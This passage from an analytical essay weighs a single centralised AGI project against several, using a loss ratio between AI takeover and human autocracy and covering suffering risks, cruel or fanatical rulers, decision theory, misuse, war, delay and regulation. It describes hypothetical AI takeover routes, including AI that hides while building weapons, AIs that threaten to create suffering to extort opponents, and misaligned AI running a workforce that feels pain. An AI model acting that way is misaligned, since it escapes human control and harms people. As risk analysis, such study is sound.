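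A ruler could also let people die through neglect, without any wish to harm them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar noted that rich countries let people in poor ones starve although preventing it would cost them little. She considers mass starvation a serious worry if AI takes over people's jobs and a few companies or countries hold all the power. Each further 10% of humanity that died under autocracy would add about 0.13 to r.

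Someone who cares about the total value of the far future has much less reason to prefer one outcome over the other. The second row uses Greenblatt's guess that AI rule would keep 10–30% of the value of human control, and the figure of at most 0.1–0.2 that MacAskill's estimates imply for an autocracy that loses all the gains from trade. On these figures, both outcomes lose most of the future's value, so r stays near 1. It rises with confidence that AI systems would have broadly human values and falls if one expects them to have alien goals.

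One reader thought autocracy would do much better than this because tyrants rarely care what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out fine even if the regions a dictator could see were dreadful. Another objected that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would send machines to turn every reachable galaxy into stored energy for himself. They disagree about whether distant resources would be worth anything to a selfish ruler, and one who could make himself immortal might well find a use for them.

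Some people who hold this view would welcome a future that AI directs. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argued for passing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The proposal covers only aligned, coherent and well-tested systems, so it does not justify an AI taking power against its developers' wishes. But accepting it lowers the value one places on rule by an autocrat who permanently locks in his present opinions, which raises r.

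Political equality pulls r towards 1, because both outcomes take away everyone's say. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that even if an enlightened government kept everyone comfortable on handouts, the future would be a lot less good than one with proper representation and deliberation. Suppose someone gives political equality a weight k and material comfort the rest, and thinks that AI takeover loses 0.7 of the comfort and autocracy 0.1. Then:

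r = [k + 0.1(1 − k)] / [k + 0.7(1 − k)]

The value of r is 0.14 with no weight on equality, 0.65 with a weight of 0.5, and 0.87 with a weight of 0.8. In the standard example, someone who puts more than about 55% of the weight on equality should reject a single project, even though they still consider AI takeover the worse outcome.

An autocracy might end, which would bring r back down. One reader argued that nearly all human takeovers would be more recoverable than most AI takeovers, since a human ruler can die, care about other people for their own sake, and change his mind under their influence. Someone asked why a ruler would not have a superintelligence advise him on cementing his power. The reader agreed that he would, and that the advice might include how to become immortal. If one autocracy in five still returned power to the public early on, and no AI takeover did, a person who cared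 only about political equality would have an r of 0.8. That person would prefer autocracy to AI takeover but would still turn down the single project in the standard example.

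## Outcomes worse than extinction

Most of the values used so far for the future after an AI takeover or under an autocracy have been at least 0, the score for extinction. A future could be worse than extinction if most of the minds in it suffered for most of their lives and nobody could stop it. Either a takeover or an autocracy might lead to such a future. The chance is probably small in both cases, but the loss could be large enough to determine whether one project is better than several.

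### How a future can score below 0

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a study in which most seriously ill hospital patients rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and confinement to bed as worse than death. They apply the same idea to civilisations by scoring a mostly happy life +1, a mostly unhappy life −1, and a life that never begins 0. By this count, a world with more unhappy lives than happy ones is worse than a world with nobody in it.

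A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. This category is broader than futures worse than extinction, which score below 0. A civilisation spread over millions of galaxies could contain a tiny minority of tormented minds who together suffer more than everyone in history, while nearly everyone else lives well. If 1% of lives were bad, the future would score 0.98 on the simple count, which subtracts the share of bad lives from the share of happy ones. It would fall just below 0 only if a bad life were counted as 100 times as bad as a happy life is good. An estimate of s-risk therefore can't be used directly as an estimate of the chance of outcomes worse than extinction.

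The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides these risks by cause. Suffering can be agential (someone intends it), incidental (a side effect of pursuing another goal), or natural. A cruel dictator would cause agential suffering, while most of the ways a misaligned AI might cause suffering are incidental.

### Adding the worst cases to the formula

Write q for the probability that an outcome turns out worse than extinction, and T for how far below 0 it then scores. A T of 1 means that the future is as far below extinction as the good future is above it. If v is now the average value of the remaining cases, the loss from an outcome is:

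L = 1 − [(1 − q)v − qT]

Suppose that in the standard example an autocracy has a 1% chance of ending this way (q_H) and an AI takeover has a 0.1% chance (q_A). These numbers are illustrative, like the others in the example. The losses then become L_H = 0.406 + 0.01T and L_A = 0.8002 + 0.001T.

| T | Loss from autocracy | Loss from AI takeover | r | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.801 | 0.52 | Single project |
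| 10 | 0.506 | 0.810 | 0.62 | Single project |
| 100 | 1.406 | 0.900 | 1.56 | Several projects |
| 1,000 | 10.406 | 1.800 | 5.8 | Several projects |

When T is very high, the worst cases account for nearly all of both losses, and r approaches q_H / q_A, which is 10.

The single project stops being worthwhile when r passes 0.69, at a T of about 16. Comparing the chances of the worst futures gives the same T. The overall chance of a future worse than extinction is 8% × 1% + 20% × 0.1% = 0.1% with several projects and 22.5% × 1% + 10% × 0.1% = 0.235% with a single project, an increase of 0.135 percentage points. Leaving the worst cases aside, the single project has an advantage of 0.021 in expected value, and 0.021 / 0.00135 is about 16.

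At a T of about 61, r reaches 1.18, and a single project would not be worthwhile even if it removed all takeover risk. When T is above about 466, r exceeds 4, and each takeover the project prevents makes the expected outcome worse.

### How moral views set T

Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally. In Sotala and Gloor's example, they consider 10²⁰ happy lives exactly as good as 10²⁰ miserable lives are bad. T would be 1 if the worst future contained as many lives as the good one, and its lives were as miserable as the good future's lives were happy.

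However, the good future on this scale is one with widely shared power, which may fall far short of the best achievable. MacAskill estimated that the average future in which humanity survives would achieve 5–10% of its potential value. If the shared-power future were only that good, and a ruler could make the universe as bad as the best future would be good, T would be 10 to 20. That range includes the break-even point of 16, so even a person who weighs happiness and suffering equally might turn down the single project. But the ruler would have to devote all his resources to causing pain. If he spent a tenth of them on it and wasted the rest, T would be only 1 to 2.

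Other moral views raise T, sometimes without limit. Prioritarians think that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is. Some people value making existing people happy but not creating more happy people, so for them the prospect of countless good lives does little to offset the risk of countless bad ones. Others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, which makes T infinite. An older view, found in Epicurean and Buddhist thought, treats happiness as the absence of suffering. On this view, a universe full of contented people is no better than an empty one, so the difference between 0 and 1 disappears. On either of the last two views, r is the ratio of the chances of the worst outcomes, weighted by how much suffering each would involve.

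These views also raise q, because under them a future in which a small minority suffers has a value below 0. Anyone who changes T on moral grounds should therefore reconsider both probabilities.

### Rulers who would want suffering

Herd argued that a ruler with obedient superintelligence would have no practical reason for cruelty. If so, q_H depends mainly on the chance that a ruler values suffering for its own sake.

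Some rulers have apparently enjoyed cruelty. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe how Hitler had the conspirators of July 1944 hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. According to Albert Speer, he watched the film repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and ordered victims' relatives to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture and imitating the victims. Althaus and Baumann characterise such people by four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits tend to occur together and last for most of a person's life, and they have no established treatment. People who have them often crave power and may be better than others at getting it.

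Althaus and Baumann acknowledge obvious weaknesses in this evidence. Nobody can test a dead dictator's personality, and historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Extremist ideas and political instability may explain the same atrocities. But several autocrats with apparently kinder characters, including Marcus Aurelius and Lee Kuan Yew, governed relatively well. Althaus and Baumann think personality can make a substantial difference in an autocracy, but they are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen the conditions on which the long-term future depends.

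Their work also bears on whether a single project could choose its leaders safely. Current tests for dark traits are mostly interviews and questionnaires, which a clever person can pass by lying. The most dangerous people have good self-control and avoid diagnosis, and many dictators passed for selfless visionaries. If screening with better tests halved q_H for autocracies that grew out of a single project, while q_H stayed at 1% with several projects, the break-even T would rise from 16 to 97.

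The closest published figure to q_H is Herd's 1–10% chance of a very bad result. He agrees that safety and reflection would not improve a true sadist, and he says his uncertainty is large. The standard example's q_H is 1%, the bottom of his range. At 10%, the break-even T falls to 0.9, so a single project would be the worse choice even for someone who thinks the worst future is only as bad as the good future is good.

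### Fanaticism and the wish to punish

Rulers may also inflict suffering because they believe the victims deserve it. A later report, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide the world into good and evil people, and accept any amount of violence against the evil ones. The report attributes eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 at least partly to fanatical ideologies. Those ten account for 68% of deaths in the 116 episodes of mass violence that killed more than 100,000 people. Fanatics of all kinds caused 69% of all deaths from mass violence in the period, and democracies caused less than 3%. The count leaves out accidental famines, and the classifications involve judgement.

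One reader objected that ideology often accompanies conquest without driving it. The Mongols, for example, wanted an empire and did not need to think their enemies evil. The reply was that pure conquerors have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever, and would be open to bargaining and changing their minds. The reply is the stronger argument for estimating q_H, which depends on how a ruler would treat people after winning.

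Death counts are poor evidence about whether a ruler would create a future worse than extinction. A ruler who killed everyone would leave a future worth 0, so mass killing is a better reason for a low v_H than for a high q_H. North Korea may be a closer model of such a future. Its regime has caused relatively few deaths in recent decades (a few hundred thousand), but nearly half of its 26 million people are malnourished, and it tortures people in camps. Even there, many lives may be worth living. Sotala and Gloor cite research in Calcutta's slums, where people reported more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders would expect, though satisfaction may not be a good measure of suffering.

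The fanaticism researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about endless punishment and kept the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked whether people should create a hell for the evil if none existed, how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and what share of humanity deserves to suffer it forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed with creating hell, chose "forever" and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all three answers.

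The answers to such a strange question may mean little, because many respondents contradicted themselves, the samples came from online panels, and translation may have changed the meaning. One reader calculated that, if the answers are taken literally, a quarter of the Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal torment, which suggests that some of them misunderstood the question or answered carelessly. People who agree with the idea also may not act on it. If 12% of possible rulers endorsed it and one in ten of those would act on it after years of reflection, q_H would be 1.2%, close to the standard example.

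Such a hell would not necessarily put the future below 0. A quarter of respondents thought that at least 7% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. If a ruler punished 7% and the other 93% lived happily, the future would be below 0 for anyone who thinks a life of unbearable pain is more than about 13 times as bad as a happy life is good. That seems a modest ratio for endless torture. But if the ruler also filled distant galaxies with happy people, the punished group would become a tiny minority, and the ratio would have to be far higher to put the future below 0.

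*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that reflection may not change the minds of fanatics, whose ideologies forbid the questioning that might correct them, or of some cruel people, who endorse their cruelty and see empathy as weakness. A more speculative danger, raised in the fanaticism report, is that a flattering superintelligence tries to make a believer's scriptures come true and creates a hell without being asked to. No serious theologian is known to have proposed anything like this, and most believers would call it blasphemy.

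The fanaticism report estimates that there are roughly 500 million to 1 billion fanatics, or 6–12% of humanity. Few of them are close to controlling advanced AI. The report counts only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly run by fanatical ideologies, and these countries together produce about 0.5% of the world's output. The leading AI companies are American. A dictator who emerged from one of those companies, or from a US government project, would probably be less likely to be a fanatic than a random person, unless turmoil from rapid AI progress spread extreme beliefs first.

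### How AI could cause suffering

An AI that took over would need workers. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour efficiently, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence might build robots or software agents that feel pain if that made them work better. An AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to look for a kinder design. Positive emotions may be less useful, since they encourage people to play, build skills and make friends, which the AI's workers might not need to do. A vast workforce could then have bad experiences and hardly any good ones.

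The AI might also run detailed simulations of people to study how they behave, or of evolution to learn where other intelligent life may have arisen. If the simulated minds were conscious, it could create and destroy enormous numbers of them, including simulated animals that suffer as wild animals do now. This risk depends on which systems can feel. If only minds with a particular kind of self-model can suffer, an AI would create few of them by accident.

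If human rulers cared only about human beings, their obedient AI might use a suffering workforce too. In a comment on the essay about reflection, Barnett suggested that the most effective way to align AI systems might involve treating them terribly, perhaps with painful stimuli. Such suffering could occur even if power were shared, so it raises q_A relative to q_H only if human rulers are more likely than a misaligned AI to notice it and care.

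An AI in conflict with an opponent that cares about suffering could try to get its way by deliberately creating tormented minds or threatening to. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people would be quicker to make such threats, and that AI systems might inherit this tendency from them.

An AI that is almost aligned may be more dangerous than one with alien goals. A system designed only to make paperclips has little reason to create anything that can feel, but one whose goals involve something like people might fill the universe with them and get a detail wrong. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering describes two versions of this near miss. In the extreme version, an error reverses the sign of a perfectly specified goal, so the AI makes everything people care about as bad as possible. In the milder version, the AI tries to create happy minds but misunderstands happiness, and they suffer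 from severe depression or anxiety.

A small error can reverse the meaning of a message. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign called a fraudulent email "legitimate" when he meant the opposite, and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. Gibberish would have done less damage than his nearly correct reply. But engineers can guard against a reversed sign in an AI's goal with several independent checks, and the essay treats that case as a toy example. In the more realistic version, the suffering is a side effect and would be much less intense than if an AI had tried to maximise it.

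The essay also leaves open whether near misses are worse overall. An almost aligned AI might know enough about human values to avoid creating the worst agony, while an indifferent one would have no such inhibition. According to the essay, human instincts probably protect against the most extreme outcome, since it is hard to imagine most people wanting as much suffering as physics allows. A machine with a mistaken goal would lack those instincts.

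### When AI takeover carries the larger tail

Nobody has published estimates of q_H and q_A that use the same definition, and the arguments above do not establish which is larger. Each cell of this table gives the T above which a single project stops being worthwhile. "Never" means that a higher T only strengthens the case for a single project.

| | q_H = 0.1% | q_H = 1% | q_H = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
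| q_A = 0.1% | 487 | 16 | 0.9 |
| q_A = 1% | Never | 47 | 1 |
| q_A = 10% | Never | Never | 3.4 |

The conclusion reverses when q_A is sufficiently larger than q_H. Swapping the example's figures, so that q_A is 1% and q_H is 0.1%, gives an r of 0.49 when T is 1, 0.28 when T is 100 and 0.13 when T is 1,000. As T increases further, r approaches 0.1. Concern about the worst outcomes is then a reason to support a single project.

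In the standard example, a single project adds 14.5 percentage points of autocracy risk and removes 10 points of takeover risk, so it increases the chance of the worst futures unless q_A is at least 1.45 times q_H. When q_A and q_H are both 1%, the project fails at a T of 47.

The arrangement may also affect q_A. A more careful project might turn some complete failures of alignment into near misses. If takeovers by its systems had a q_A of 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the break-even T would fall from 16 to 12. But AI systems from several projects would have more rivals to threaten. If takeovers had a q_A of 1% with several projects and 0.1% with one, the overall chance of the worst futures would be 0.28% with several and 0.235% with one, and no value of T would count against the single project.

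Using a single T for both outcomes is another simplification, because intended suffering could be far more intense than accidental suffering. Suppose a takeover had a 10% chance of ending in a future with a T of 1, and an autocracy had a 0.1% chance of ending in one with a T of 1,000. The ratio r would then be 1.52, even though the takeover would be a hundred times as likely to end in a bad future.

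### Whether small probabilities should decide

A choice that depends on a 0.1% chance of disaster may seem unreasonable, and philosophers have long debated how much small probabilities of enormous stakes should influence decisions. Those who think such probabilities should always count in proportion to the stakes call their position fanaticism, though the term here has nothing to do with ideology.

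The debate rests on a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous prizes. Suppose you have a guaranteed prize, and someone offers you one ten times as valuable in return for cutting your current chance of winning by 1% of its value. The offer looks good, and so does the next one on the same terms. But after 1,000 exchanges you have a 0.004% chance of an unimaginably large prize and will almost certainly get nothing. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory must accept one of three awkward results. On reckless theories, the whole series of exchanges is worth making. On timid theories, at least one exchange is not worth making, even though it offers an enormous gain for a tiny extra risk. On the remaining theories, each exchange is an improvement but the last position is not better than the first.

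Francis, in a summary of the paper, gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. Staying at home without toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop is too timid, and borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark because you might win the lottery tomorrow is too reckless. When the outcomes involve suffering instead of prizes, the timid position means accepting a vastly worse outcome to make a disaster very slightly less likely.

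Ignoring outcomes below some probability threshold can keep tiny probabilities from determining the result, but the result then depends on the threshold and on how one groups the outcomes. In the standard example, a cruel autocracy has a probability of 0.08% with several projects and 0.225% with one project. A threshold of 0.1% would exclude it in the first case and include it in the second, exaggerating the difference between them. Splitting the cruel autocracies into ten types, each with its own small probability, could put them all below the threshold in both cases.

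Another approach is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. A cap of 10 on T would keep r at or below 0.62 in the standard example, and the single project would remain the better choice. But near the cap, a tenfold increase in the number of tormented minds would barely affect the decision, which many people would find hard to accept.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. Those who reject it must decline attractive trades, and must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or react absurdly to tiny differences in probability. For example, according to a summary from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, someone who rejects fanaticism but wants to treat small and large stakes alike must sometimes choose a minuscule payoff over a vast one that is almost indistinguishably less likely. Rejecting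 fanaticism can also make rankings depend on remote events that the choice can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. It often requires people to refuse a ranking they already know they would adopt if they learned more.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney prefers an intermediate view he calls permissivism, on which some of these gambles are neither better nor worse than the safe option, and a reasonable person may choose either. He also offers two modified versions of expected value for people who still want to reject fanaticism. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that ignoring very small probabilities would not by itself remove the case for giving the far future great weight.

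The standard example lies mostly outside this dispute, because a single project adds about a 1 in 740 chance of a future worse than extinction, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing. The dispute matters more when the probabilities are much smaller and T is much larger. If q_A is a tenth of q_H, r is 1.56 both when q_H is 1% and T is 100 and when q_H is one in a million and T is 1 million. Surveys and biographies can give some support to a figure near 1%, but no available evidence could distinguish one in a million from one in 10 million. With T at 1 million, if q_H were one in 10 million instead, r would fall to 0.56 and the single project would be the better choice.

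### Whether trade could prevent the worst

Preventing the worst outcomes might also take little sacrifice. A ruler or an AI that does not care about suffering loses little by avoiding it, so anyone who does care could offer something in return for using a slightly less efficient workforce that feels no pain. *Two sources of human misalignment* makes this point about purely selfish actors. It considers trade much harder with people who want others to suffer, because they would have to give up the suffering they want. Fanatics may also see compromise as a betrayal.

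The subjects of an AI would have as little to offer in trade as the subjects of an autocrat. But an AI that had taken over might treat them better if another civilisation offered it something in return. Greenblatt thinks such an offer could also lead it to spare people's lives. Such offers may also invite extortion. Sotala and Gloor warn that if one powerful AI aimed to reduce suffering, others could create suffering to extract concessions from it.

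If trade prevented 90% of the worst cases under both outcomes, the break-even T would rise from 16 to about 160, and the single project would be acceptable on most views that allow happiness to compensate for suffering. But the argument that trade prevents the worst cases is strongest for suffering that nobody wants. If trade cut q_A to 0.01% and left q_H at 1%, the break-even T would fall slightly, to 15, because the single project would prevent fewer of the worst outcomes but add just as many cruel autocracies.

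## Effects the two-risk formula leaves out

The formula weighs AI takeover against human autocracy and treats every other future as equally good. This simplification doesn't affect the result if a single project leaves the chance of every other catastrophe unchanged. If the project changes any of those chances, the formula needs another term.

Write x₀ and x₁ for the overall probability of a third catastrophe with several projects and with a single project, and Δx for the reduction, x₀ − x₁. Write d for the loss from that catastrophe divided by the loss from AI takeover. A single project is then better when:

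Δa + d × Δx > r × Δh

Δx is negative if a single project makes the catastrophe more likely. Any further catastrophe adds another term of the same kind.

Suppose that in the standard example a single project also cuts the risk of catastrophic misuse of AI from 5% to 2%, and that such misuse would be as bad as AI takeover, so d is 1. The left side grows from 10 points to 13. Autocracy can now arise only in futures with neither takeover nor misuse, so its probability is 10% of 75% with several projects and 25% of 88% with one. The difference happens to still be 14.5 points, so the break-even r rises from 0.69 to 0.90. Someone with an r of 0.8 would switch from preferring several projects to preferring one.

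### Misuse of widely available AI

The usual argument for such a term is that widely available AI might help small groups build weapons of mass destruction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial and some have been mixed, but none has destroyed the civilisation that drew it. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail there because physics students would work out the method, and a ban on glass or batteries would require constant surveillance. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only nine states have such bombs.

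Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. He considers this an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

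A single project would leave fewer models to steal and one policy on who may use them. However, it would not supply the policing and global governance that Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world needs, and it could not control models that developers elsewhere release. It could do these things only if it became powerful enough to police everyone, which is also when autocracy is most likely. A reader who assigns the project a large Δx should therefore usually raise c₁ too.

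The size of d is also open to dispute. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Civilisation could recover from either. If such a disaster left the future worth 0.9, d would be 0.125, and removing 3 points of misuse risk would raise the break-even r to only 0.72.

The best evidence on probability concerns much smaller disasters. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over thirty years, the chance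 of at least one such epidemic would be 8.6% at the lower rate and 36.5% at the higher. A single project could cut civilisational risk by 3 points this way only if it prevented the whole 28-point increase and about one in nine of these epidemics would otherwise have killed around a billion people, ten thousand times the minimum.

Better AI would also improve vaccines, protective equipment and network security. Whether these defences are enough depends largely on cost. If a virus costs an attacker a few dollars per infection, protection has to be cheap enough to give to everyone. Defenders also have to deploy their measures worldwide before the first attack, against every weapon a very capable system could design, while an attacker needs only one that works. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, credits openly released models with preventing concentrated power but thinks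 they require strong defences against misuse. Narrower controls could also help without a monopoly. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

Seth Herd expects a secure ruler to be fairly benign, and is much more afraid of many people having obedient AI. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* he argues that anyone with an AGI that can improve itself could tell it to hide while it builds factories and develops weapons, until it could win. The first to do so would probably succeed, so each has a reason to act before the others. Herd thinks a handful of governments might coexist this way for a while, as nuclear powers have, but not indefinitely.

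Suppose each holder has a 1% chance per year of attacking. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one attack is 33% with two holders and 70% with six. A single Western project with a Chinese rival would mean two holders, so it would reduce the danger without ending it. Strict limits on who may train the most capable AI could have much the same effect.

Herd's argument also requires separating two outcomes of an attack. If the first attacker wins and rules, the result is a human autocracy, which belongs in c₀. Only cases where the fighting itself ruins civilisation belong in x₀. Counting a successful attack in both would exaggerate the case for a single project.

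### War and national leadership

A single project might make war between great powers more likely, for instance by provoking a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Bostrom worries about weapons that favour whoever strikes first, because they give even a peaceful government a reason to attack. Herd adds that an early AGI would probably have to stop foreign projects by sabotaging their software and then monitoring them, and that this could escalate to nuclear war. He thinks a government is more likely than a company to try this.

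On the other hand, a larger lead might make an attack on the project look hopeless, and one project would be easier to bind by treaty than five companies. Neither effect has a published estimate. If a single project raised the risk of a war half as bad as AI takeover by 2 points, the left side of the rule would fall by 1 point and the break-even r would fall from 0.69 to 0.62.

Which country leads may also matter. Hadshar and Davidson ask whether we should prefer a world where the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship, but they do not answer. Autocracy risk already covers part of this question. Suppose autocracy has a 40% chance if China leads and a 10% chance if the United States leads with several projects. Raising the chance of an American lead by 10 points would then cut autocracy risk by 3 points. If the United States led with a single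 project and a 25% autocracy risk, the same 10 points would cut it by only 1.5. A separate term is needed only for someone who thinks that futures without autocracy would also be better under one country than the other. Researchers at Forethought doubt that centralising would do much for the American lead.

### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it brings everyone's risk of death down to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once, with a probability x of killing everybody, lengthens the average life if:

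(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If safety improves over time, the best wait in Bostrom's model is usually no more than a few years. The wait is longest when safety improves slowly but still fast enough to justify waiting. He favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

A one-year delay would mean losing about 62 million lives, or 0.75% of humanity. For someone who values only existing people and otherwise accepts the standard example, a single project that arrived a year later would reduce the left side of the rule by about 0.8 points and lower the break-even r to 0.63. But it is uncertain whether a single project would be slower, because pooled computing power might speed it up and bureaucracy might slow it down. If the project used the extra year to remove more than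 about one point of takeover risk, the delay would be a net benefit.

The 97% figure is hard to accept as a guide to policy. By the same arithmetic, a deal that kills 97% of people today and gives each survivor 1,400 years would be worth taking. Häggström, who describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper found very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and the delay lowers existential risk, which implies that a year matters very little.

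### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of the future even if no AI disobeys and no one seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Labor income has made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and it funds most of the spending that guides what companies make. If AI does the work, that income shrinks. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can use their wealth to influence law and public opinion.

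Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose out to firms that did not, so this result could come about without anyone wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. In their milder version, people stay rich but gradually lose influence, while in the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot meet their basic needs.

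Competition drives much of this process, but mostly among the firms and countries that use AI, and a merger of developers wouldn't end that. A monopolist that sold its best systems sparingly might slow the process down. A monopoly might also speed the process up, because a government that owned the main source of wealth would need its citizens even less. If the milder version is half as bad as AI takeover, a single project that made that version 4 percentage points less likely would raise the break-even r to 0.83, and one that made it 4 points more likely would lower the break-even r to 0.55.

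### Autocracies that end

A temporary autocracy does far less damage than a permanent one if a good future follows. The calculation values a permanent autocracy at 0.4 and ignores the harm done by one that falls early. The table assumes that a ruler needs 20 years to make the regime permanent and keeps v_A at 0.2.

| Yearly chance that the regime falls | Chance that it falls within 20 years | r | Better arrangement in the standard example |
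|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.75 | Several projects |
| 1% | 18% | 0.61 | Single project |
| 5% | 64% | 0.27 | Single project |

How quickly a ruler entrenches himself matters as much as how strong his opposition is. If obedient AI let a ruler secure himself in two years, a 1% chance of losing power each year would leave r at 0.74, and several projects would again be better.

AI takeovers would rarely be reversible. The spread of dangerous models is also hard to reverse, since nobody can recall copies of a model's weights. If a government starts with several companies, it can merge them later. If it starts with a single project instead, it may be unable to break that project up once it runs an automated workforce and much of the state. This is a reason to keep several projects for as long as a merger could still come in time.

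The main argument against waiting is that a merger in the middle of a crisis would be badly designed. Forethought agrees that if centralisation is bound to happen, it is better to work early on a good version. But it does not think centralisation is bound to happen, because governments can also get involved through defence contracts and partnerships with companies.

### More than two options

A government that fears AI takeover has options besides merging the developers or leaving them alone, such as regulating several projects. Suppose that regulation cuts takeover risk from 20% to 14% and leaves autocracy risk at 10%. The expected loss, in units of the loss from AI takeover, is 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.183. This is lower than the single project's expected loss of 0.2125, even though regulation reduces takeover risk by less. The formula also does not settle who may impose a single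 project.

Regulation would still match the single project if it removed only 2.9 percentage points of takeover risk, because it adds no autocracy risk in this example. A regulator with power over every developer could add some autocracy risk. At a takeover risk of 14%, regulation remains the better choice until autocracy risk reaches 16.9%. For anyone who expects regulation to work, the comparison between the single project and regulated companies also matters, and there the single project would have to bring takeover risk down to 6.6% to break even.

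**Licensing.** The United States has moved towards licensing AI models without passing a law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). It then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 until agencies had tested it. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributed the request to the model's capabilities. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates one.

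Informal licensing is the kind most likely to raise autocracy risk, since a president could make approval depend on loyalty. Three bills in Congress would give licensing a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three as setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model.

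Approval before release would come too late to prevent some takeovers, because developers use new models internally first. Hadshar and Davidson instead suggest that a central body approve the training of significantly more capable AI. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) identifies the limits on how agencies make regulations as the main legal obstacle to such approval rules in the United States. Classifying dangerous research as secret would be harder, since courts rarely let a government forbid publication in advance.

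Hadshar and Davidson's narrower project, which would only train and test models for private companies to adapt and sell, could not charge the public monopoly prices or use its products to shape opinion. If it had a takeover risk of 12% and an autocracy risk of 15%, its expected loss would be 0.186, almost the same as under regulation. Its weak point is its own use of AI for research, because its leaders would control the strongest systems before anyone else saw them.

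*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds a stopping rule. The project would set measures of progress on alignment in advance, keep revising its estimate of how hard the problem is, and halt if it was not on track. This would address the danger more directly than a merger alone, provided the leaders obeyed the rule when a rival was close.

Proposals to slow or pause AI development differ in scope. The AI Futures Project's deal between the United States and China would slow development without stopping it. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky want a treaty of unlimited duration that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. If a slowdown with several projects cut takeover risk to 8% and left autocracy risk at 10%, its expected loss would be 0.126, the lowest of any option here.

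A deal with China would be hard to get. If a failed attempt left the race unregulated, with a loss of 0.24, the attempt would need a 24% chance of success to match the single project, and the AI Futures Project gives its plan only a 5–20% chance. If the fallback were regulated companies, the attempt would be better than a single project at any chance of success. Axios lists a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement also doubted the plan, arguing that a government that believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify a deal with China would take over the companies instead of leaving superintelligence in private hands.

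### Good and bad versions

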